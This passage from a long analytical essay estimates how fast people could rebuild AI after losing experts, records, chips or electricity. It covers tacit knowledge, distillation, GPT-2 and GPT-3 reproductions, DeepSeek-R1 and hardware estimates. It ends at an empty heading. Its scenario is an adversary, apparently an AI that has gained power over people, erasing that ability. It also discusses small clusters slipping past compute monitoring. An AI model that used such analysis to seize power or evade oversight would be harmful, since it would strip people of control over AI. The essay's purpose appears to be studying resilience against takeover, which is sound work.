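In the tests, where x is 1, recipe B is 3% worse, and a sensible beginner would drop it. But B improves slightly faster as compute increases. It overtakes A at about 19 times the compute, when x^0.01 reaches 1.03, and is almost 4% better at 1,000 times. The exponents differ so little that random variation in a few short runs could hide the difference. Fitting such curves to several sizes of model helps, but researchers still need to judge whether the curve will continue.

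Choosing data raises a similar problem. Suppose a team has an excellent collection of 100 billion tokens and wants it to make up a tenth of the training text. A test run on 100 billion tokens would use only a tenth of the collection, once. A full run on 11 trillion tokens, the length of SmolLM3's, would go through the whole collection eleven times, and the model might start memorising it. Someone who has made this mistake before will check how many times the full run repeats the data.

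*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compared models from many developers and found that advances at the frontier came mostly from more compute. Techniques private to one company made a larger difference to smaller models, by reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. A world that lost its frontier experts might therefore be able to build equally capable models by using more compute. But the developers in the comparison all employ people who can keep a large training run going, so it doesn't show how much extra compute would help a team without such people.

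### How the skill spreads and how companies guard it

The quickest way to acquire this skill is to hire someone who has it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first Claude model to the public two years later. Three former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers started the French company Mistral in April 2023, and by September it had released a model that did better than larger ones from Meta. In both cases, a handful of people had enough experience to start a new team, and they then taught the people they hired.

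Nearly all of the DeepSeek researchers whom Stanford HAI traced had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left the country to study. Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, found 80 who had been affiliated with an American institution. Most of them are now in China, and they are the most cited group in the company's pool of researchers. So DeepSeek benefited from people who had worked in the United States, but an affiliation with an American university is very different from years inside OpenAI. The company was founded in 2023 and had a model close to the frontier by the end of 2024. Able people with published papers, a lot of processors and some contact with other researchers can evidently learn most of what they need in a couple of years. DeepSeek's researchers could also download working models and examine them directly, whereas the British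 laser builders whom Collins studied needed to meet somebody with a working laser.

Companies try to slow this down with trade secret law. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. These cases are largely about files and specific methods, because courts generally let employees take their general skill and experience to a new job. California, where many of the companies are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. The law therefore protects explicit knowledge better than the tacit knowledge in employees' heads.

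Companies have more control over what they publish. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and a breakdown of its training text, but withheld both for GPT-4. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* concludes that a meaningful part of the progress in efficiency is proprietary, so techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume. This secrecy means the newest methods could be lost, as Greek fire was.

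Ordinary turnover does not seem to threaten the field as a whole. More than half of the people who published computer science on arXiv in 2021 published nothing there in 2025, yet the number of authors nearly doubled. About two-thirds of the 2025 authors had arrived since 2021. Li, Niu and colleagues found that 70.7% of people whose first computer science paper had an experienced co-author published again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers. Experienced researchers may pick better students, but the difference is also what one would expect if contact with them helped.

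### Is the skill moving from people to machines?

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading laboratories. Engineers who no longer write training programs may gradually lose the ability, and new engineers may never acquire it. People may therefore be forgetting how to build AI without any adversary making them. But the skill may also have become easier to recover, because anyone with a good model can use it to get expert help.

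The best evidence for forgetting comes from Anthropic, an AI company. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group had saved hardly any time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill needed when a training run fails.

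How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups. Three groups asked for explanations or made sure they understood the code, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The other three left the thinking to the assistant, and their averages ranged from 24% to 39%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, though, so the better scores may partly reflect existing differences between them.

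Other studies have found mixed effects of AI use on people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate results but made people do worse once it was removed, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. In another trial it describes, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised people's scores when they later worked without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite competitions.

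These studies are all about people learning something, so they cannot show how fast an experienced engineer forgets. They suggest that the supply of new experts could shrink while output keeps rising, and that nobody would notice until the AI was unavailable. By then it might be hard to catch up. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* works through a case in which a community loses a tenth of its experts each period and takes four periods to train a replacement. After three periods, 73% of the original experts are left, so a community that always needs 100 experts must start with about 137.

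There is also some evidence that experts' knowledge can be recovered. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model used experts' decisions, instead of their own explanations, to put the knowledge behind those decisions into words, and the results could help novices. If this works for training runs, a model could use a laboratory's detailed records of its engineers' decisions to teach their successors.

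Both readings can be right about the same engineer, who may be helpless without a model and very capable with one. Erasure then depends on which models people can still use. A company can withdraw a hosted model at any moment, and the laboratories' internal models would be no help if one of them were the AI that had gained power over people. People would have to rely on downloaded models, which are somewhat weaker, and on their own ability to notice when a model's advice was wrong. That ability seems to decline more than any other when people let AI do the work.

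### If only 1,000 were left

Even if something stopped 99.9% of a million capable people from ever working on AI again, 1,000 would remain.

Which people remained would matter more than how many. If 5,000 of the original million had worked on frontier models and the losses fell at random, about five of them would remain, and the chance of losing them all would be less than 1%. But an adversary would probably start with the staff of the well-known laboratories, whose names are on papers and professional networking sites. The remaining 1,000 might then include nobody who had ever kept thousands of chips working together.

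Each of the 1,000 could still train a small model in an afternoon on a single suitable processor. Once they had found one another and had enough compute, they could also reproduce a model from a few years ago, since Hugging Face thinks two or three people could handle Llama 3's pretraining. Building a frontier model would take them much longer, even though they would outnumber DeepSeek's researchers by almost five to one. DeepSeek recruited people whose skills fit together and could follow what other laboratories were publishing, while these 1,000 would be strangers with overlapping skills and many gaps. They would have to discover by trial and error what the lost experts knew. Judging by DeepSeek's history, this might take a few years if the chips were available.

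They could start teaching at once. If every capable person teaches s others each year, and all of them go on to teach, then after t years there are

1,000 × (1 + s)^t

capable people. A class of 20 a year is modest for a university course. It would give 21,000 people after one year and 441,000 after two, and the total would pass a million early in the third year. Skill that people acquire only by working beside an expert would spread far more slowly. If each expert trained one newcomer every three years, the number would double every three years and take about thirty to grow a thousandfold. The frontier does not need a million people, however. Starting from five experts, the same slow apprenticeship would produce 160 in fifteen years, which is nearly the size of DeepSeek's research team, and trial and error would probably get there sooner.

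The calculation also leaves out people who couldn't already build AI. Tens of millions of programmers would be unaffected, and many of them could work through a textbook or an online course in a few months without meeting any of the 1,000. To keep the number of capable people low, an adversary would also have to stop others from learning for as long as the books and courses survived.

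## Rebuilding AI from an incomplete record

If an adversary destroyed most of the books, papers and programs but missed some, people would try to rebuild AI from what remained. Nobody has tested how long that would take. But AI developers often work from an incomplete record, because the first company to build something has kept part of its method secret. The time they take to catch up gives some idea of how much knowledge people could lose before rebuilding became slow.

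### Copying GPT-3

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, it published the design and training settings but kept the weights and training code private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, traces what other developers did next, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta was the first to reproduce GPT-3 itself. Its OPT-175B came out after 23 months and scored about 2% worse on average across 14 tests. EleutherAI, an independent research group, also tried to copy GPT-3, but its largest model had only 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

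The main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Cottier estimated that money and experience could partly replace each other. A team with about $10 million for compute would have needed only four people with a combined two years' experience training models with at least a billion weights. With $2 million, it would have needed skills and hardware that only three to seven laboratories had. A richer team can manage with less experience because it can afford more failed runs.

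Missing documents and code mattered less. Cottier's estimates, with the ranges that he was 90% confident in, are:

| Part of the record | Effect on the project | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training code, not public | Delayed EleutherAI by two months | One to six months |
| Training code, not public | Delayed Meta by two weeks | One to six weeks |
| Large dataset and the code to prepare one, not public | Delayed EleutherAI by four weeks | One to ten weeks |
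| GPT-3's training settings, public | Saved EleutherAI one month | None to three months |

These are judgements about a few projects, and the ranges are wide. But even without the published settings, EleutherAI's delays would have totalled only about four months.

A more general finding can be worth more than a particular program. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. By its formula, a model with 15 billion weights could match GPT-3 if it trained on about four times as many tokens. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives the compute for each:

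GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

smaller model: 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³

A builder who did not know this would need three times as much compute for the same result. That would be a serious expense, but it would not stop a rich company or a government.

### GPT-2 for $48

Rebuilding GPT-2 has become a standard exercise. OpenAI trained the largest version in 2019 on 32 chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the 200-line microgpt, has been finding cheaper ways to do it. In May 2024 he trained the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20, using about 4,000 lines of code (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). His next project, nanochat, used about 8,000 lines to cover the whole process, from cutting text into tokens to a web page for chatting with the finished model (Willison 2025, *nanochat*).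 By January 2026, a model trained with nanochat for three hours, at a cost of $73, could beat the largest GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests (Karpathy, quoted in Willison 2026). In March, Karpathy's *nanochat* page recorded a two-hour run that cost about $48.

Some of this saving comes from faster chips and some from knowledge. The original run took 5,376 chip-hours and the March run about 16, a 330-fold reduction. The newer chips are roughly 8 to 16 times as fast, depending on how precisely they do the arithmetic. That leaves a factor of roughly 20 to 40 for better methods, software and data. One of these improvements, a better collection of text, cut the training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Someone with today's chips who had forgotten all of these improvements could still train a GPT-2 for about $1,000 to $2,000.

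Karpathy had almost every advantage, however. He co-founded OpenAI, used software and datasets that others had prepared, and got advice from Alec Radford, the lead author of the GPT-2 paper. So the project is poor evidence of what an outsider could do with an incomplete record. But it makes the task much easier for the next person, who can run one script and set the model's size with a single number.

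### DeepSeek-R1 and an undisclosed method

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but did not publish the method and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained its training method.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. Each round of training went as follows:

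1. The model generated 16 answers to the same problem.
2. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
3. The program compared each reward r with the others in the group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training procedure changed the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Ignoring format, each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives each correct answer 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Each correct answer has a stronger effect when fewer answers are correct.

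The model's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had yet shown it examples of this. The team later added a few thousand examples, mainly because the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

OpenAI's secrecy thus protected the general method for only months. But DeepSeek was missing only one stage of a process it otherwise understood. It already had a strong pretrained model and had published the formula for comparing answers in early 2024, before o1 appeared. Answers generated by OpenAI's models may also have helped. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in the pretraining text contained many such answers, but say this was not deliberate.

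### Rebuilding from a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could rebuild the software behind 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference. Each agent received a paper, some clarifications from its authors and a single processor. It could search the internet but could not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. It had up to 12 hours to write a program that would reproduce the paper's results.

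The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the 20 tasks into 8,316 requirements. A language model judged whether the agent had met each one, and the score was a weighted average. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for a doctorate in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. It did better than the people at first, but hardly improved after the first hour. Almost no one could probably have achieved a perfect score, since even the authors' own code was often incomplete or contained errors.

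Running all these experiments is expensive, so a cheaper version of the test checks only whether the code looks right. o1 scored 43.4% on this version in 2025. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Agents can now write most of the code that a paper describes, although o1's results on the cheaper test only weakly predicted its results on the full test. Much of the papers' original code is also online, so newer models may have learned some of it during training. That would make the test less fair, but a model that could reproduce lost code from its training would be just as useful to somebody trying to rebuild it.

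Qwen has also released the weights of the model on which Qwen3.8-Max is based. The model has 2.4 trillion weights, which even at half a byte each would fill the memory of fifteen H100 processors. Few people could run it at home, but a university or a medium-sized company could. If the frontier laboratories and their hosted models disappeared, someone with a copy could still use it to turn old papers into working programs.

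Agents have been worse at coming up with ideas that nobody wrote down. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that agents have found ways to speed up nanochat. But when Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to work on a similar contest to train a small model as efficiently as possible, they needed people's records to keep improving. Over about 10,000 runs, they were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ones. Such agents would be most useful to rebuilders who already had many of the methods.

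### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them. In distillation, the developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to predict its answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the text comes from the teacher. DeepSeek used R1 this way to teach several smaller models to reason, and they did better than the ordinary versions of the same models.

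Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. It gives the student's developers examples of good answers, but not the teacher's training data, its discarded experiments or the software that kept thousands of chips working. The developers still need to know how to train a model, and they need a teacher, which they could download. Imitation alone rarely makes a student better than its teacher.

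How much Chinese companies have depended on distillation is disputed. In September 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting abilities from American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. TechRadar reported that China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year. In its own account of R1, DeepSeek credits reinforcement learning for the model's abilities.

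The best public figures on distillation come from Anthropic. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The journal concludes that engineering alone did not explain the Chinese companies' efficiency. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the three companies collected 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many, so these exchanges could not have replaced pretraining. They could have made a large difference after it, when developers use far less text and its quality matters more. Distillation can therefore be very important to a company's products even if its engineers are highly skilled.

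Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has argued that abilities copied in this way may not last because American companies are getting better at detecting and blocking the requests (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A student model keeps what it has already learned, but its developers would fall behind if they could not make the next advance themselves. Similarly, people rebuilding after the loss of the frontier laboratories could learn from the surviving models, but would then have to do their own research.

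### Multiple discovery

History offers a more general reason to expect that people would recover lost ideas. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They concluded that such advances depend less on one exceptional person than on whether the necessary earlier knowledge is available. In 1961 Robert Merton, who had studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber, went further and argued that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single author only because rivals stopped working when they heard that someone had beaten them.

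Such lists can exaggerate by counting loosely similar work as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that they confuse a kind of invention with a particular one, as if everybody who built a steamboat had invented the same boat. The historian Thomas Kuhn had found that no two of the several people usually credited with discovering the conservation of energy in the 1840s had said quite the same thing.

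Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight in a neural network affects the loss. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying calculation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, so a strict historian might not count his work and theirs as the same discovery. The distinction hardly matters to someone trying to rebuild AI, because any method that gives the right numbers would work.

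A more serious problem is that the people on these lists started with nearly the same knowledge. Newton and Leibniz had both read earlier work on tangents and areas. Their independent success is good evidence that somebody would rediscover one missing idea, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the surrounding ideas disappeared too.

People rebuilding AI, like people rebuilding nuclear weapons, would know from the start that it is possible, which would help even if they had no idea how it worked. Suppose there were ten equally promising lines of research, only one of which would succeed, and each took a year to test. A team that gave up after three failures would have a 30% chance of finding the right one. If the team knew that one of the lines worked, it would keep going and find it after five and a half years on average. If it also remembered that the answer involved predicting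 text, and this ruled out all but three of the lines, the average would fall to two years.

Cottier found that before OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute to make such a model, but did not know how useful it would be or how predictably models improved with size. He estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have discovered this in about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. This estimate is for laboratories that already had everything else they needed.

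### Removing the record in stages

The table below estimates how long it would take to rebuild AI as more knowledge is lost, with each row adding a loss to those above it. In every row, the existing chips, the electricity supply and the rest of society stay as they are, and nobody interferes with the rebuilders. The times are guesses, and the evidence supports the order of the rows much better than any particular number.

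| What disappears | Time to a small language model | Time to a model like GPT-3 | Time to a frontier model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier laboratories' private notes, code and weights | None | None | A few months to a year |
| All other machine learning papers, textbooks, code and models | Weeks | Six months to two years | Two to five years |
| Everyone who has trained a model | One to five years | Five to fifteen years | Ten to thirty years |
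| University mathematics and programming | Decades | Decades to centuries | Decades to centuries |

If the laboratories lost their private notes, they would still have the people who wrote them. Those people would remember the main methods but not every setting or the results of thousands of failed experiments, so they would have to repeat some work. They would also have no old training runs to compare with new ones, and Hugging Face's team noticed the fault in SmolLM3 through such a comparison. Everyone else would still have the downloadable models, which are only a few months behind the best. DeepSeek's success after o1 suggests that a good team can close a gap of this size quickly.

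Losing the public record as well would be a much larger setback, but hundreds of thousands of practitioners would remain, and many of them could write down the attention formula from memory. They would have to replace PyTorch and other shared software. People who remember what PyTorch did could probably write a small replacement in a few weeks. Karpathy's 4,000-line program trained a GPT-2 on Nvidia's chips without it. Software for training on thousands of chips would take longer, as would finding good mixtures of training text again. The delays that Cottier estimated for EleutherAI and Meta suggest months for each missing piece, but both teams could use other people's tools for everything else. The guess of up to two years for GPT-3 allows for many pieces being missing at once.

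If everyone who had ever trained a model were gone too, the world would still have tens of millions of programmers, along with mathematicians, statisticians and physicists. More than a billion people would remember using a chatbot, and quite a few would remember that it was a neural network that predicted the next word, which is a very good hint. Some of the mathematics would also survive under other names. Weather forecasters, for example, calculate how each starting value affects the final error in a forecast, in essentially the same way that backpropagation calculates how each weight affects a network's error. Somebody would probably combine the hint and the mathematics within a few years and train a small network on text.

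Making it good would be harder. The rebuilders would have to find a design that trains reliably at scale, learn how to choose text and work out how to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The original researchers took 34 years to get from the account that popularized backpropagation to GPT-3, but for much of that time their computers were too slow and many of their colleagues thought neural networks were a dead end. GPT-3 came only eight years after a neural network won an image recognition contest in 2012 and changed many minds. Rebuilders would have fast chips and would know that the approach works, so eight years seems the better guide. But they would start with fewer experienced people than the researchers of 2012 had, so the guess runs to fifteen years. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that able beginners can do design work fairly quickly, though its three physicists had a library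 to read.

The last stage would remove calculus, linear algebra, probability and the ability to program. People would still have school arithmetic and many computers that they could use but not change. Multiple discovery suggests that someone would eventually work out calculus again, but about three centuries separated Newton and Leibniz from Linnainmaa. Rebuilding would take much less time than that, because people could study the surviving computers and would know what was possible.

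By then, however, it would be unreasonable to assume that the chips and electricity supply were unchanged. The engineers who run power grids and chip factories use the same mathematics and also write software. Without that knowledge, the machines would start to fail long before anyone rediscovered neural networks. To delay AI by generations in this way, an adversary would have to destroy knowledge that most of modern industry depends on.

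## Knowledge without chips and electricity

An adversary that could not erase the knowledge might instead take away the chips and electricity that people need to use it. Most of the cost of the early bomb programmes was for nuclear material, so a lack of hardware could be a serious obstacle for AI too.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments could regulate AI through compute because of four properties:

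- Detectability: a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields and use as much power as a town.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same processing power at once. Anyone can copy a published paper, even after its host deletes it.
- Quantifiability: inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
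- A concentrated supply chain: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

They rate the other things that go into a model, and the finished model, in the same way:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
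| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but history supports the low rating for algorithms. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute is still concentrated in a few companies and countries. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

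Withholding chips is harder than these figures suggest. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia despite American export controls, or about 100,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that a data centre could be underground or inside another industrial building, and that a satellite picture does not show what the chips are computing. This last problem matters to a government that wants to allow some uses and forbid others, but would not matter to an adversary willing to destroy every large data centre it found.

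### How much hardware a training run needs

The rule of six operations per weight per token shows how much hardware a builder would need. Take a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and 10 billion tokens of text:

6 × 124 million × 10 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

A good gaming graphics card might sustain 5 × 10¹³ operations a second on this work. At that rate, it would finish in about 41 hours. At 450 watts, it would use 18 kilowatt-hours, less than an average American home uses in a day.

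The same card would take about 63,000 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. If 100,000 such cards could work together without losing any time, they would need about eight months.

The largest runs are somewhat bigger than this. The largest one known to Epoch AI trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷, according to New York Times figures quoted by Parekh (2026). OpenAI used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's recent chips for it, according to a post by Nvidia's chief executive reproduced by the Japanese blogger 今泉 (2026).

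| Model | Operations | Time on one card | Cards needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 41 hours | 1 |
| SmolLM3 | 2 × 10²³ | 130 years | 130 |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 200 years | 200 |
| A run of 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 63,000 years | 63,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 320,000 years | 320,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10²⁷ | About 630,000 years | About 630,000 |

Processors made for data centres are faster. Each H100 in the SmolLM3 run managed roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months. They would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, which would require a power station and a connection to it. Training GPT-3 again would take about 50 H100s running for a year and drawing 64 kilowatts, which a single diesel generator could supply. Losing the electricity grid would therefore stop frontier training,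 but smaller training runs could continue on generators.

A frontier model may not need the largest training run. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more, and guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them.

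Developers also need compute for more than the final training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe. People who had lost their chips but remembered the results could skip many of these experiments, so their knowledge would make up for some of the missing hardware.

### Chips that survive

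The world has far more chips than one training run needs. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the number sold through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. If an adversary destroyed 99% of them, about 200,000 would remain, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month if people could bring them together. A single large site might be enough, since Lee calculated that the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs every month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025).

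There are also billions of phones and computers, which nobody could collect quickly. Fifty million gaming cards could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11 hours. But the processors in a training run have to keep exchanging results, and home internet connections are slow. GPT-3's weights fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a connection of 100 megabits a second would take nearly eight hours to receive one full set of corrections. Training GPT-3 took about 94,000 steps, so receiving a set after every step would take 83 years.

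In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found that groups of processors could train a model together while exchanging data only once every 500 steps, with little loss of quality. That would cut the 83 years to two months. But they tested the method on small models, and GPT-3 would not fit in the memory of one gaming card, so people would also have to split it among several. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on processors spread over three continents, although these were H100s in data centres. Sastry and colleagues did not expect phones and similar devices to be suitable for training the most powerful models, and nothing since has shown that they are. Scattered gaming cards could probably train something like GPT-3, but it would be slow.

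### Better algorithms

Better training methods reduce the number of chips people need. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute required to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold improvement each year and about 20,000-fold in ten years. If it continued for five more years, a result that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 7 × 10²³, which 450 gaming cards could perform in a year.

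People with few chips would probably gain much less than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced in language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, 29 times less to reach a harder one, and about 77 times less at the scale of leading models in 2017. For tiny runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, the paper suggests that all the advances of a decade together may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20.

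The cheap reproductions of GPT-2 fit this finding. They used 20 to 40 times less compute than the original, but if the compute needed had halved every 8.4 months over the same seven years, they would have used about 1,000 times less.

A shortage of chips would also slow further progress. *My picture of the present in AI* lists labour and compute for experiments as inputs to algorithmic progress. People who kept their knowledge would keep the improvements they already had, but they could not count on another halving every eight months.

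### Cheaper use and cheaper training

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of training it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

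This doesn't mean that training a model of that ability also becomes 13 times cheaper every year. Using a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the cost depends mainly on the number of weights. The cost of training depends on the amount of text as well, and developers can make a model cheaper to use by training a smaller one on more text:

| | GPT-3 | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|
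| Weights | 175 billion | 3 billion |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens | 11 trillion tokens |
| Operations to use it, per token | 350 billion | 6 billion |
| Operations to train it | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ |

SmolLM3 matches or beats GPT-3 on many tests and takes 58 times less compute to run, but training it took only about a third less compute. Distillation can have a similar effect, because a small model may need little compute only after someone has trained the large model it learns from.

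Part of the fall in price is commercial. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, which would explain why, after two years, the decline slows to 4.7-fold per year. Buyers may not save much. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason before they answer.

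The hardware barrier is still weaker for using AI than for building it, because running a trained model takes much less computing power than training one. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. People who had saved such a model would have a working AI without training anything, though it probably couldn't compete with a dominant AI that had its own data centres.

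### Could people forget how to make chips?

If nobody could make new chips, the existing ones would gradually fail. At a failure rate of 10% a year, half would be gone in less than seven years, but about 200,000 of the 20.2 million would still work after 44 years. Real chips may fail faster as they age, and their power supplies and network equipment would need replacing too. Even so, the stock would last a long time unless someone destroyed it.

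Knowledge of how to make chips seems easier to lose than knowledge of how to train models. The hardest part is lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns, so the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off extremely smooth mirrors. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that one of these machines costs about $250 million and weighs 180 tons, and that ASML needed nearly two decades to perfect the technology.

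Owning the machine is not enough to make good chips. In a simple model where defects fall at random, the share of chips without a defect is

e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D the number of defects per unit of area. An H100 covers about 8.1 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of the chips would be perfect. With one defect per square centimetre, only 3 in 10,000 would be. Manufacturers can sell some chips with faulty parts switched off, so the real results are better, but a factory that is slightly dirty or badly adjusted can still ruin nearly everything it makes. A beginner would do better with smaller chips, since 37% of those covering one square centimetre would be perfect even at the higher rate.

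Much of the skill of reducing defects is tacit. Intel used to require engineers building a new factory to copy a working one in every detail that might affect the process, even if no one knew whether it did. This policy, called Copy Exactly, would have protected Intel against mistakes like the missing impurity in Fogbank. When TSMC had trouble equipping its first advanced factory in Arizona, it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan.

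A student can practise training a model on one graphics card, but practising EUV lithography requires the machine itself. The lithography specialists work for a few companies, and each knows only part of the process. They resemble the small guilds in Ben-Oren and colleagues' model, which sometimes lost everything they knew. An adversary could put advanced chipmaking out of reach by destroying far fewer sites than it would take to eliminate machine learning textbooks.

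### The Chinese EUV machine

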